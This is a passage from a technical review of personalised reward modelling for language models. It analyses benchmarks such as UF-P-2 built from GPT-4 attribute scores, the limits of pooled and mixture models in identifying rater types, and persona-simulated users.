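| Pooled | 61.82 | 56.15 | 58.12 | 53.53 |
| VPL | 61.11 | 56.04 | 58.37 | 54.20 |
| CoPL or PLUS | 63.81 | 62.57 | 69.40 | 62.10 |
| True attributes known | 64.53 | 61.52 | 69.10 | 70.60 |

CoPL did about as well as the models that were given each user's group. With four attributes it did slightly better, perhaps because it shares what it learns across groups, while the comparison models are trained separately for each group. It also did nearly as well on 100 new users.

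But knowing the group didn't help much. With two attributes, the model that knew it was right only 64.53% of the time. The user network predicted unseen labels with 85% accuracy for two attributes and 90% for four, as long as both the user and the answers were already in the network. So sorting these users into groups seems easier than reading two unfamiliar answers and predicting which one GPT-4 scored higher on a given attribute. Choi and colleagues suspect that their language models were too small to pick up the subtle differences involved. Their larger model, with 7 billion parameters, raised the 64.53% to 66.80%.

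On UF-P-2, PLUS matched the model that was given each user's attributes, using only two to four past choices per user. In UF-P-4, each user values one of 15 possible subsets of the four attributes, too many to distinguish reliably from two to four choices. There, PLUS fell more than eight points short of the model given the attributes.

Training the summariser made most of the difference on UF-P-2. Summaries from the same model before training gave 59.90%. Summaries from GPT-4o, a far more capable model, gave 59.30%, even with a larger reward model. Better general writing or reasoning therefore probably doesn't explain why the trained summaries were useful. The training objective only requires summaries that the reward model can use, and with two types of user, any two distinguishable phrases would be enough. Nam and colleagues do show plain, accurate summaries from Pets, though, such as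 one that describes the user as interested in cats and not dogs. PLUS gained much less on PRISM, where the labels come from real people.

### Why the pooled model scores 50% in one paper and 62% in another

For the pooled model's accuracy on two-attribute data, Poddar and colleagues report 49.84%, Nam and colleagues 58.12%, Choi and colleagues 61.82%, and Kim and Kim 62.59%. Better language models can't explain the rise. If two raters give opposite labels to every pair, a model with one score per answer matches one rater and not the other on each pair, so its accuracy is 50% whichever language model it uses. Accuracy can be well above 50% only if the data include pairs on which the raters agree, pairs that only one of them labelled, or more labels from one rater than from the other.

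In Choi and colleagues' two-attribute population, the pooled model scored above chance overall because the helpfulness and honesty raters label some pairs alike. Its accuracy was 74.52% where the groups agreed and 49.86% where they disagreed, and its overall score implies that they agreed on roughly half of the test pairs. VPL scored 72.73% and 50.26%, so it had learned the shared preferences but nothing about the differences between users.

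Kim and Kim probably tested on similar data. They describe UF-P-2 as the 2024 dataset, but they don't say which pairs they filtered out or how many labels favour each side. They report 55,636 training samples for the two types of user in UF-P-2 and 111,272 for the four in UF-P-4, an average of 27,818 per type in both. Both evaluation sets have 3,021 samples per type.

The 2024 filters, by contrast, left nearly twice as many pairs per rater in UF-P-4 as in UF-P-2. Some of the 27,818 samples may be copies of the same pair with different context sets, so the totals can't be compared directly with the 2024 figures. But two different filters would be unlikely to give exactly the same average size per type in both training and evaluation. The match suggests that Kim and Kim drew both versions from one pool of pairs, as Choi and colleagues did, and their pooled scores are within a point of each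 other. The published description doesn't make clear whether both versions came from one pool.

The intermediate figure from Nam and colleagues is also puzzling, because they say they removed the pairs on which all users agree. Ties might explain it. If two answers have equal helpfulness scores but different honesty scores, only the honesty rater has a preference, so the raters don't agree. A filter that removes only pairs on which all users agree would keep this one, and a pooled model could learn to predict its one label.

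Because of these differences, the reported gains are not directly comparable. If users agree on about half of the pairs in Kim and Kim's data, SPL's 1.1-point lead on UF-P-2 corresponds to a little over two points on the pairs where the rater's identity matters. VPL's leads of 25 and 29 points in the 2024 paper come from a test made up entirely of such pairs.

The mixture may also contribute to posterior collapse. On the original UF-P-2, a reward network that ignores $z$ can't do better than chance, so training pushes it to use the context set. On mixed data, it can reach about 62% from the text alone, so $z$ has much less to add. Testing this would require training VPL on both kinds of data with the same language model and KL weight, which none of the four groups did.

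## What the construction guarantees before any model is trained

On UF-P-2, VPL beat the pooled model by about 25 points. Most of that lead follows from how Poddar and colleagues built the dataset, and one can predict it with arithmetic before training a model.

### The 50% ceiling

The two raters in UF-P-2 disagree on every pair and their labels count equally, so a pooled model can't exceed 50% accuracy, no matter how much data it has or how well it is trained.

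The ceiling rises when the raters sometimes agree. If they agree on a share $s$ of the pairs and supply equal numbers of opposite labels on the rest, the best possible pooled model scores

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}.$$

A perfect personalised model scores 100%, so its lead is at most $(1-s)/2$. The filter sets $s$ to zero, which raises this limit to its largest possible value, 50 percentage points.

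Filtering has a large effect because the two raters rarely disagree. It keeps only about 4,000 of UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs, or one in 16. Without the filter, and with ties counted as agreement, the best pooled model could reach about 97% accuracy, so a personalised model could beat it by at most about three points. A 25-point lead on the filtered pairs equals a lead of about 1.6 points across all 64,000. Those few pairs may still matter a great deal to users, but the size of the lead depends mainly on how many other pairs the benchmark includes.

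The construction doesn't guarantee that a personalised model will score above 50%. If a coin flip had decided which answer in each pair counted as more helpful, the pooled ceiling would be the same, but no model could predict the labels on new pairs better than chance. VPL's score is therefore evidence that something in the text separates the helpfulness rater's choices from the honesty rater's.

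### How far eight labels go

To do well on UF-P-2, a personalised model must identify the rater and then predict which of two new answers that rater would pick. Both steps depend on telling the more helpful answer from the more honest one.

Imagine a model that gets this right 75% of the time, with independent errors from pair to pair. For each context pair, it judges which answer is the more helpful and checks whether the rater picked it. If the judgement is right, the label points to the right rater, and if the judgement is wrong, it points to the other one. Eight context pairs therefore give eight votes, each with a 75% chance of being correct. If the model goes with the majority and splits ties at random, it names the right rater with probability

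$$\sum_{k=5}^{8}\binom{8}{k}\,0.75^{k}\,0.25^{8-k} + \frac{1}{2}\binom{8}{4}\,0.75^{4}\,0.25^{4} \approx 0.886 + 0.043 = 0.929.$$

On a new pair, the model predicts the label correctly if it is right about both the rater and the answers, or wrong about both:

$$0.929 \times 0.75 + 0.071 \times 0.25 \approx 0.71.$$

The same calculation for other context sets shows how quickly the labels do their work:

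| Labelled pairs in the context set | Chance of naming the right rater | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 84% | 67% |
| 8 | 93% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75% |

The assumed 75% is close to the accuracy of real models. When Poddar and colleagues trained VPL on the honesty rater alone, it scored about 77%. Using 77% in the calculation gives 74% on new pairs, within a point of VPL's score on UF-P-2. The match may be partly luck, since the honesty experiment used different pairs and a real model can give more weight to the context pairs that are clearest to it. Still, a model that judges text moderately well could reach VPL's score by taking a majority vote.

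The vote works so well because the two raters disagree on every context pair. If eight pairs were drawn at random from the unfiltered data, there would be about a 60% chance that the raters disagreed on none of them.

Prediction is also easier because the raters never depart from their type. If each rater followed their type only 80% of the time, each vote would be correct with probability $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65$. The model would then identify the rater's type correctly 80% of the time, and its accuracy on new labels would fall from 71% to 59%. Even with the rater's type known for certain, accuracy would reach only 65%.

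### What labels can't tell apart

The researchers built the types into UF-P-2, so a model only has to assign raters to them. With real people, we also need to know whether types exist at all, and we may not be able to determine that from the labels.

Suppose many raters each give one anonymous label on the same pair of answers, and the labels split evenly. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that three different populations fit this result. Everyone might be choosing at random. Half might always prefer one answer and half the other. Or everyone might think the answers equally good and pick one only because the form has no option for a tie. Collecting more labels of the same kind can't distinguish these populations.

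The difference matters because random choices call for averaging, lasting disagreement for personalisation, and hidden ties for a better question. In simulations where the anonymous labels matched, Saravanan and colleagues found that a rule based on those labels alone picked the right response about as often as chance. A rule that also used repeat labels from the same raters, and answers to a form that allowed "no preference", picked it reliably.

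Repeat labels help because they show whether raters agree with themselves. If every rater chooses at random, two labels differ half the time, whether they come from one rater or two. If the population is split into two equal and firmly opposed halves, two raters chosen at random also differ half the time, but no rater contradicts themselves. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the variance of raters' average labels measures lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this variance is twice the difference between the rate at which two raters disagree and the rate at which one rater's repeat labels disagree, provided that a rater's repeat labels are independent given that rater's tastes. That condition fails if raters simply remember their first choice.

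Shirali and colleagues similarly prove that most practical learning methods can't use anonymous labels, however many there are, to estimate how much rewards vary between people, but that pairs of labels from the same person are enough.

A measure of variance can support the claim that people differ in lasting ways. It can't show that they fall into types. To see why, suppose each rater has a fixed chance $p$ of picking the more helpful answer over the more honest one. In one population, $p$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so there are no types. In another, half the raters have $p = \tfrac12 + c$ and half have $p = \tfrac12 - c$. If each rater labels $d$ pairs, the probability of $k$ helpful choices is

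$$P(k) = \binom{d}{k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^{k}(1-p)^{d-k}\big].$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives powers of $p$ no higher than $d$. The labels therefore depend on the population only through the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$, called its first $d$ moments. Two populations that share these moments cannot be told apart from their labels.

| Average of | Even spread | Two equal types | Two equal types with $c^2 = 1/12$ |
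|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $p^2$ | 1/3 | $1/4 + c^2$ | 1/3 |
| $p^3$ | 1/4 | $1/8 + 3c^2/2$ | 1/4 |
| $p^4$ | 1/5 = 0.200 | $1/16 + 3c^2/2 + c^4$ | 7/36 ≈ 0.194 |

Choosing $c^2 = 1/12$ makes the second moments equal, and the third moments then match automatically. Since $c$ is about 0.289, one type picks the helpful answer 79% of the time and the other picks it 21% of the time. With two or three labels per rater, nobody could distinguish these two types from a population with no types.

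With four labels per rater, the two populations differ slightly. The chance that a rater makes four helpful choices is 0.200 for the even spread and 0.194 for the two types. The chance of a two-two split differs more, at 0.200 for the even spread and 0.167 for the two types, because the two types include no raters in the middle. Telling the populations apart with a 5% risk of error either way would take roughly 1,000 raters with four labels each.

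Even that would rule out only these particular types. Three types that pick the helpful answer 11%, 50% and 89% of the time, and make up 28%, 44% and 28% of raters, produce the same distribution of labels as the even spread when each rater gives up to five labels. By a standard result on numerical integration, $k$ suitably chosen types can match any spread of $p$ for up to $2k-1$ labels per rater. With eight labels per rater, as in UF-P-2's context sets, five types can always fit as well as a continuum.

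In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) use the same principle to study an easier problem, ranking chatbots by their average benefit to users. They prove that the number of repeat comparisons required from each user on a task grows with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average benefit between any two chatbots. No algorithm can avoid this, even with unlimited users. They also note that most people give few labels. In a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

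This example leaves out the fact that a real rater's chance of picking the helpful answer changes from pair to pair. As with the weighted users described earlier, this variation can help distinguish types from a continuum, but only if the score gaps differ enough between pairs. If every pair trades one point of helpfulness for one point of honesty, a rater with a weight of 0.51 on helpfulness makes the same choices as a rater with a weight of 1. A continuum of weights then produces two perfectly separate groups, however many labels each rater supplies.

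### Theorems about mixtures of types

Statisticians have worked out when labels determine the types in a population, assuming it has types. They call a mixture identifiable if no other set of types and group sizes produces the same label probabilities. Mixtures are generically identifiable if this holds with probability one when the types' rewards are chosen at random.

*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is generically identifiable if there are at least five items to compare, even when the labels are anonymous. Four items aren't enough because they form six pairs, which give only six equations for seven unknowns (three reward gaps for each type, plus the relative size of the groups). Five items give ten equations for nine unknowns. The theorem assumes exact knowledge of how often raters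 prefer each item to every other item, so it doesn't indicate how many labels a real study would need.

One exception is two equally large groups with exactly opposite rewards. Their combined labels split evenly on every pair, whatever the rewards are, so they look like coin flips. UF-P-2 has this structure because its two raters are equally common and make opposite choices on every pair, although Zhang and colleagues regard such cases as special enough that researchers can reasonably assume them away in practice. A model can tell the two raters apart only because each context set contains labels from a single rater.

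Rankings of several answers contain more information than single comparisons. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings by filling the places from the top down. Each place goes to one of the remaining answers, with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that a mixture of $k$ such models isn't identifiable when raters rank $2k-1$ or fewer alternatives. They also prove that two types are identifiable with four or more alternatives. Their results on generic identifiability start at six alternatives and cover up to two types with six or seven alternatives and up to six types with eight or nine. UltraFeedback has four answers to each instruction, so complete rankings of one instruction's answers could identify two types but could not be relied on to identify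 three or four.

Zhao and colleagues apply their result to an earlier analysis that sorted voters in an Irish election into four blocs, using their rankings of five candidates. For four blocs, the limit they proved applies whenever there are fewer than eight candidates. A quite different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well, and they argue that the original analysts should have justified their claim to have found the right blocs.

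*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to preference data for language models, where each prompt has its own set of answers. In its example, half the raters rank four answers A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. Swapping the last two answers in both rankings gives a second population, with rankings A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Rankings of any two or three answers look the same in both populations. But raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population and D to C in the second. To learn which preferences go together, we need either rankings of all four answers or several labels known to come from the same person.

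Li and colleagues also trained a small language model to sort simulated rankings into types. With three or four types and only two answers per ranking, it did no better than random guessing, but it recovered the types from longer rankings. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, likewise argue that comparisons of two answers are too limited for learning hidden differences between raters, and that researchers need to collect preferences over three answers.

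Each of the mixture theorems assumes that the population contains a certain number of types. If so, enough data of the right kind will reveal what the types are. But a model with two types will produce two types even if the assumption is false.

### Types where none exist

Psychologists ran into this problem with growth mixture models, which sort people into classes according to how some measurement changes over time. Bauer and Curran (2003), in *Distributional Assumptions of Growth Mixture Models*, simulated data from a single population in which the measurements didn't follow a bell curve. Models with several classes still scored better on standard measures of fit than the correct one-class model. Growth mixture models assume a bell curve within each class, and a single bell curve is symmetric. The sum of two can be lopsided, so adding a second class improves the fit to skewed data even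 when that class corresponds to no real group.

Something similar can happen with preference labels. Suppose raters' chances $p$ of picking the helpful answer vary continuously with density $2p$, so that twice as many raters are near 0.8 as near 0.4. If each rater supplies three labels, the labels have exactly the same distribution as those from a population with two types, in which 64% of raters have a chance of 0.84 and the other 36% have a chance of 0.36. A researcher who fitted two types would fit the labels perfectly and find a majority that favours helpfulness and a minority that favours honesty, even though neither group exists.

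### What success and failure are worth

Success on UF-P-2 shows that a method can find types when they are present, but not how often it would report types in a population that has none.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a group of real raters contains distinct types, and we have a method that finds types in 95% of the populations that have them. A positive result raises the 20% to only 21% if the method also finds types in 90% of the populations that don't have them, but to 83% if it does so in only 5%. Benchmarks made of attribute raters help to estimate the 95%, but the value of a positive result depends heavily on the false positive rate.

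A lead over the pooled model is particularly weak evidence for types. In the population with $p$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of all choices go to the more helpful answer, so a pooled model scores 50%. A model given each rater's $p$ and the more helpful answer in each pair would predict the kind of answer that rater usually picks, and would be right 75% of the time. Its 25-point lead would be as large as VPL's on UF-P-2, even though this population has no types.

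Separate clusters in the model's description of its users would be more specific evidence, but they too need to be compared with results from users who vary along a continuum. The honesty-only experiment by Poddar and colleagues used a population without differing types and showed that VPL's accuracy didn't suffer. But accuracy alone can't show whether the model divided identical raters into groups, and identical raters are an easier check than a continuum.

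Simulated types help in developing methods because they make failures easier to diagnose. When a method fails on real people, the population might have no types, the raters might have given too few labels, or the method might be faulty. In UF-P-2, the types exist, the raters always follow them, and every context pair is informative, so a failure points to the method or to how it processes the text. Researchers noticed posterior collapse in VPL on data of this kind. A method that can't separate two opposed raters under these conditions probably won't find subtler differences between people. However, any errors in GPT-4's scoring that survived the filter would limit the score every method could reach.

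Simulation also makes it easy to supply the missing comparison, because a population without types is no harder to create than one with them. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) makes this comparison for CODuel, a method that uses other people's choices to learn a new user's tastes faster. The experiments simulated 300 users who made 20 choices each, and measured excess regret, roughly how much users lose while the system is still learning what they like. Compared with learning about each user separately, CODuel cut excess regret by 76% to 85% with two types of user and by 33% to 64% with eight. It gained nothing on average on a control population designed as a null case, but it still cut excess regret by 24% to 28% on a population with no types, in which users' tastes varied continuously.

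## Whether GPT-4's four scores resemble differences between people

All the attribute raters in UltraFeedback-P derive from the scores of a single judge, GPT-4, which rates each response separately on each attribute. These scores describe the responses, but they don't show whether some people care only about helpfulness and others only about honesty.

In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) also built a helpfulness rater and an honesty rater from UltraFeedback and kept only the pairs on which the two conflict. They presented the test as a "real-world example". The prompts and answers are realistic enough, but the disagreement is between two columns of GPT-4's scores rather than between people.

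### How closely the scores go together

A person who wants helpful answers and a person who wants honest ones will choose differently only when one answer is more helpful and the other is more honest. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured how often this happens in UltraFeedback and in HelpSteer, a dataset with scores from people. They calculated the Pearson correlation between helpfulness and each of the other attributes. The correlation is 1 when two scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. They also counted how often the two scores rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, leaving out ties. The last column shows the share of ties, calculated from their counts of pairs, though a few of the "tied" pairs may lack a score.

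| Attribute compared with helpfulness | Judge | Correlation | Opposite orders, ties excluded | Pairs tied on at least one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.635 | 18% | 47% |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.698 | 16% | 37% |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.615 | 19% | 52% |
| Correctness | People | 0.853 | 3% | 56% |
| Coherence | People | 0.635 | 7% | 66% |
| Complexity | People | 0.236 | 20% | 77% |
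| Verbosity | People | 0.256 | 23% | 68% |

GPT-4's scores mostly move together. Tsoi and Dönmez used all six response pairs for each UltraFeedback instruction, and the helpfulness and honesty scores rank only about 10% of those pairs in opposite orders. Poddar and colleagues started from one pair per instruction, which may be why they kept even fewer for UF-P-2, about one in 16. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following.

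The human scores come from *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), for which about 200 Americans, recruited through a contractor, rated answers from 0 to 4. These raters hardly separated helpfulness from correctness, partly because Wang and colleagues chose the other four attributes, including correctness, as likely ingredients of helpfulness. Together, those four account for 73% of the variation in helpfulness.

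Truthfulness is UltraFeedback's closest equivalent to HelpSteer's correctness, but its correlation with helpfulness is much lower. GPT-4 may draw finer distinctions than people do, or its scores may contain more random error. One reason to suspect error is that UltraFeedback's answers come from 17 models of very different ability, while a single model wrote all of HelpSteer's, and a wider range of quality should raise the correlations. The comparison is only suggestive because the two datasets also define these attributes differently.

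In fact, the correlations would look the same if GPT-4 could perceive only one thing. Suppose each answer has a single overall quality $Q$, and each score is that quality plus its own random error:

$$\text{helpfulness} = Q + e_1, \qquad \text{honesty} = Q + e_2$$

If $Q$ accounts for 63.5% of the variation in each score, the two scores correlate at 0.635. Subtracting one from the other leaves $e_1 - e_2$, which is pure error. In this imaginary dataset the helpfulness rater and the honesty rater would still disagree on plenty of pairs. When score gaps follow bell curves with correlation $\rho$, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that the two scores rank a pair in opposite orders with probability

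$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

which is 28% for a correlation of 0.635. The observed figure of 18% is lower, probably because scores from 1 to 5 turn many close calls into ties. So neither the correlations nor the number of conflicts can establish that the four scores measure four different things.

### The check against human raters

Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's. They took 400 pairs of answers, 100 from UltraFeedback and 100 from each of three other test sets, and asked three students to pick the better answer in each pair or call a tie. GPT-4 agreed with the individual students 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. Random guessing among the three verdicts would give 33% agreement.

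GPT-4 did better against the students' majority verdict, matching it 68.6% of the time. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained only on UltraFeedback's averaged scores predicted the human choice in about 67% of pairs, on average across four other datasets. These results are encouraging for UltraFeedback's original purpose, which was to train one reward model for everybody.

The students' verdicts have little bearing on attribute raters, because the students were asked only which answer was better overall, not which was more honest. In the imaginary dataset, where all four scores measure one quality with independent errors, each score would correlate with the true quality at about 0.80. Averaging the four would cancel much of the error and raise the correlation to about 0.93. GPT-4 could therefore agree well with people overall even if the differences between its four scores were random.

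The students' disagreements with each other matter more here than their agreement with GPT-4. They gave different verdicts on over 40% of pairs, and a personalised model would have to predict which student gives which verdict. If attribute raters resemble people, one student should tend to choose the answers GPT-4 scored as more honest, for example, and another the more helpful ones. Cui and colleagues did not look for this pattern, and three students would be too few to say much about a population.

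Another comparison in the same paper suggests that GPT-4 misjudges correctness in particular. On coding, maths and logic questions, it declared fewer ties than the students and judged one of the tested chatbots more harshly. Cui and colleagues then had an expert work out the right answers, and the resulting wins, ties and losses closely matched the students' verdicts. GPT-4's truthfulness scores may have the same weakness, since they depend on spotting factual and logical errors.

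### How the filter concentrates errors

A mistake in either of two scores can create a false disagreement, and the pair then passes a filter meant to keep only disagreements. Scoring errors that would hardly matter in the full dataset can therefore make up much of the filtered one.

As an illustration, ignore ties and suppose that honesty and helpfulness really conflict in 3% of pairs. Suppose also that GPT-4 gets the order wrong 2% of the time on each attribute, independently. A real conflict passes the filter if both orders are right or both are wrong:

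$$0.03 \times (0.98^2 + 0.02^2) \approx 0.029$$

A pair with no real conflict passes if exactly one order is wrong:

$$0.97 \times 2 \times 0.98 \times 0.02 \approx 0.038$$

The filter keeps about 6.7% of pairs, and 57% of those are kept only because of an error. Before filtering, 4% of pairs contained an error. If the two attributes never really conflicted, the filter would still keep 3.9% of pairs, all because of errors.

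We can't tell from the size of UF-P-2 how much of it is error. An error rate of 2% would be very low for judgements on which people disagree so often, and the resulting 6.7% is close to the share of pairs that Poddar and colleagues kept. But a judge who never made mistakes would produce a dataset of the same size if the attributes really conflicted in 6.7% of pairs.

The accuracy of reward models does put a limit on the error. Take a pair in which answer A is really better on both attributes, but GPT-4 got one of them the wrong way round. If its errors are random and equally common on both attributes, nothing in the text indicates which score is wrong. The helpfulness rater picks A half the time and B half the time, and no model can predict the label better than chance. If a share $n$ of the retained pairs is like this, then even a model that gets all the others right has

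$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - n) + \frac{n}{2} = 1 - \frac{n}{2}.$$

VPL scored 74.75% on UF-P-2, so the unpredictable share $n$ can be at most about half. The 57% in the illustration is slightly too high, since it would cap accuracy at about 72%. The true share is probably well below half, because VPL must also get some of the predictable pairs wrong. If it gets 90% of them right, 38% of the dataset is unpredictable.

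An experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar supports this. They simulated a rater who gives three quarters of the weight to instruction-following and the rest to truthfulness, then tested reward models on pairs of answers where the two scores conflict. When the gaps between answers on the two scores were uncorrelated in the training data, the model got 64.5% of these pairs right. When the correlation was 0.6, close to the level in UltraFeedback as a whole, accuracy fell to 59.7%. Conflicts between the scores are therefore partly predictable from the text, but reward models learn to predict them less well from ordinary data, where the two attributes usually favour the same answer.

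Conflicting pairs can also be useful for training. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (November 2026) describes a method that chooses which pairs to have labelled. The paper reports that when the method had to spend the same budget only on non-conflicting pairs, average reward fell in all nine settings, though only slightly on UltraFeedback. The conflicts in that experiment are between reward functions, so they may not correspond to conflicts between people.

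### Habits of the judge

Predictable differences between the scores may still be peculiar to GPT-4. A judge that habitually gives higher honesty scores to cautiously phrased answers, whether or not the caution is warranted, would produce labels that a reward model could learn easily. The limit on random error doesn't apply to such mistakes.

Cui and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 chat models received relatively high scores for honesty, and they attribute this to Meta's training of the models on human feedback. Three of the 17 models in the pool are Llama 2 chat models, so nearly a third of random pairs compare one of them with another kind of model. A reward model could therefore predict the honesty rater's choices fairly well by recognising the Llama 2 style. That style might reflect real honesty or just a manner of writing, and the labels don't distinguish the two.

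Length is another candidate. Tsoi and Dönmez trained language models to balance helpfulness against a second attribute, with various weights on each. On UltraFeedback, every trained model scored worse on the second attribute than the starting model, as if the two goals conflicted. But the trained models' answers had also become very long and repetitive, in some cases averaging over 900 words. When they generated the answers again with repetition suppressed, the models trained on helpfulness and honesty scored higher than the starting model on both at every weight. The same happened with instruction-following, but truthfulness still declined.

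Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's scores may track answer length more closely than HelpSteer's human scores do. They are cautious about the cause because suppressing repetition also changed the wording and content of the answers. Their scores come from ArmoRM, a reward model whose training data include UltraFeedback. Still, much of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and honesty seems to have come from how the models generated text.

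A different judge can produce different labels. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 ICML workshop study, used three automatic scorers to rescore 500 random pairs from a widely used binarized version of UltraFeedback. This version reduces the scores to one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. Skywork, a general-purpose reward model trained without UltraFeedback, matched the binarized label on 73.0% of pairs, and ArmoRM in its general-purpose setting matched it on 74.6%. The part of ArmoRM that rates safety matched it on only 45.2%. *Helpful or Safe?* interprets this as a sign that the labels favour helpfulness over safety, and so reflect one set of values among several reasonable ones.

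The Skywork result is the stronger of the two general results, given ArmoRM's training data. The safety result is harder to interpret. With 500 pairs, the margin of error runs from about 41% to 50% agreement with the labels, so the safety scorer's choices may be almost unrelated to the labels instead of opposed to them. Cui and colleagues also didn't deliberately include prompts about safety, and a safety score for a recipe or a summary may reflect little more than style. The study gives good reason to doubt that UltraFeedback's labels measure universal quality, but only labels from people could show whether any group would choose as the safety scorer does.

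### Qualities and tastes

Even perfectly accurate scores for honesty and helpfulness might be a poor model of how people differ, because most people want both. Participants in the survey for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) rated the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness clustered at average ratings between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of about 15. Hardly anyone resembles the honesty rater in UF-P-2, who gives no weight to whether an answer is useful.

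People can want the same things and still trade them off differently. Laptop buyers generally want both low weight and long battery life, but some will accept a shorter battery life for a lighter machine and others won't. Similarly, one person might prefer a definite plan even if it is less certain to be right, while another might prefer an answer with caveats.

This reply is right as far as it goes, but attribute raters greatly exaggerate the disagreement it predicts. Suppose again that a user gives weight $w$ to helpfulness and $1-w$ to honesty. If answer A leads by $a$ points on helpfulness and answer B leads by $b$ points on honesty, the user picks A when

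$$w > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The two raters in UF-P-2 have weights of 1 and 0, so they disagree whatever the gaps are. In a population whose weights all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, agreement depends on the gaps. If both gaps are one point, the threshold is 0.5 and the population splits. If A leads by two points and B by one, the threshold is 0.33 and everyone picks A. If the gaps are reversed, the threshold is 0.67 and everyone picks B. These people weigh honesty against helpfulness differently, but they would agree on many of the pairs that UF-P-2 retains as conflicts.

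The PRISM survey doesn't directly measure the weights people use when choosing, however. After each conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how well their favourite answer had done on the same qualities, and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. These two sets of ratings correlated strongly with each other, except for safety, but only weakly with the priorities the same people had stated in the survey. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the models or the design of the task may have interfered. Stated priorities were also bunched near the top of the scale, which probably contributed, since a priority that nearly everyone shares can't explain much of the difference between their choices. Inconsistency in people's judgements would also weaken the correlation. People's real trade-offs might therefore be more or less extreme than their survey answers indicate.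 Finding out would require each person to make many choices between pairs of answers where the qualities conflict.

Other attributes look more like tastes. In HelpSteer, the more verbose answer was rated less helpful in 23% of the pairs whose answers differed on both scores, so raters evidently didn't treat length as a virtue in itself, and people could plausibly have lasting preferences for long or short answers. PRISM's participants agreed much less about the importance of values, creativity and diversity than about factuality, and UltraFeedback has no score for any of the first three. Their ratings of how important it is for a model to align with their values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, and roughly followed a bell curve, with no sign of one group that cares and another that doesn't.

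## Users simulated by personas, and a direct comparison with the people they imitate

Attribute raters can disagree only about the four qualities that GPT-4 scored. Persona raters, which are language models playing a described person, could disagree about anything from politics to tone of voice. Researchers can easily produce thousands of descriptions, but the personas' choices are evidence about people only if real people who fit the descriptions would choose the same way. A 2026 experiment tested this directly by having GPT-4o stand in for several hundred people who had taken part in the same study.

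### Building a population of personas

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) created 1,586 personas to represent the US population. They took basic characteristics from individual responses to a Census Bureau survey, then added personality traits at the rates found in published research, and values, quirks and mannerisms from a hand-picked list. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent and wrote open-ended details such as lifestyle. The personas therefore have realistic combinations of characteristics like age and income, but much of what might shape a person's taste in answers comes from the list or from GPT-4.

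The questions come from PRISM, whose participants wrote their own prompts. Castricato and colleagues removed very short prompts and those without a question mark, then had GPT-4 discard the ones that seemed unlikely to divide opinion. This left 3,868 of the 8,011 prompts.

To make a preference pair, GPT-4 first answers a question without seeing any profile. It then receives a persona's profile and rewrites the answer to reflect that persona's values. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the preferred one. Each persona has 200 pairs, for a total of 317,200.

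These labels are assumptions about what the personas would choose. When Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 play the personas and pick between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had also written both answers and part of each profile, so the result mostly shows that GPT-4 is consistent with itself.

Under this design, the generic answer also loses every time, so a pooled model could perhaps predict most of the labels by learning to recognise rewritten answers, without learning anything about individual personas. In UF-P-2, by contrast, pooled models can't do better than chance.

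### What the human judges checked

*Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas and found that only 22 explicitly discussed how representative their personas were. Castricato and colleagues used human judges, recruiting 80 people online and giving each of them one of 20 personas to imitate, with four people to each persona. The participants expressed preferences on ten questions as their persona would, and the researchers compared the majority view of three participants with the choices of language models playing the same persona.

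They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two raters each choose either answer half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, and agreeing on 85% of questions gives a kappa of 0.7. GPT-4's kappa values were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, and Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did.

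The agreement is high, but the participants were pretending too. The result shows that people and language models draw similar conclusions from a description. If both assume that a retired farmer wants blunt answers, they will agree even if retired farmers want something else. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated feedback may not match real preferences.

### Role-playing the participants in PRISM

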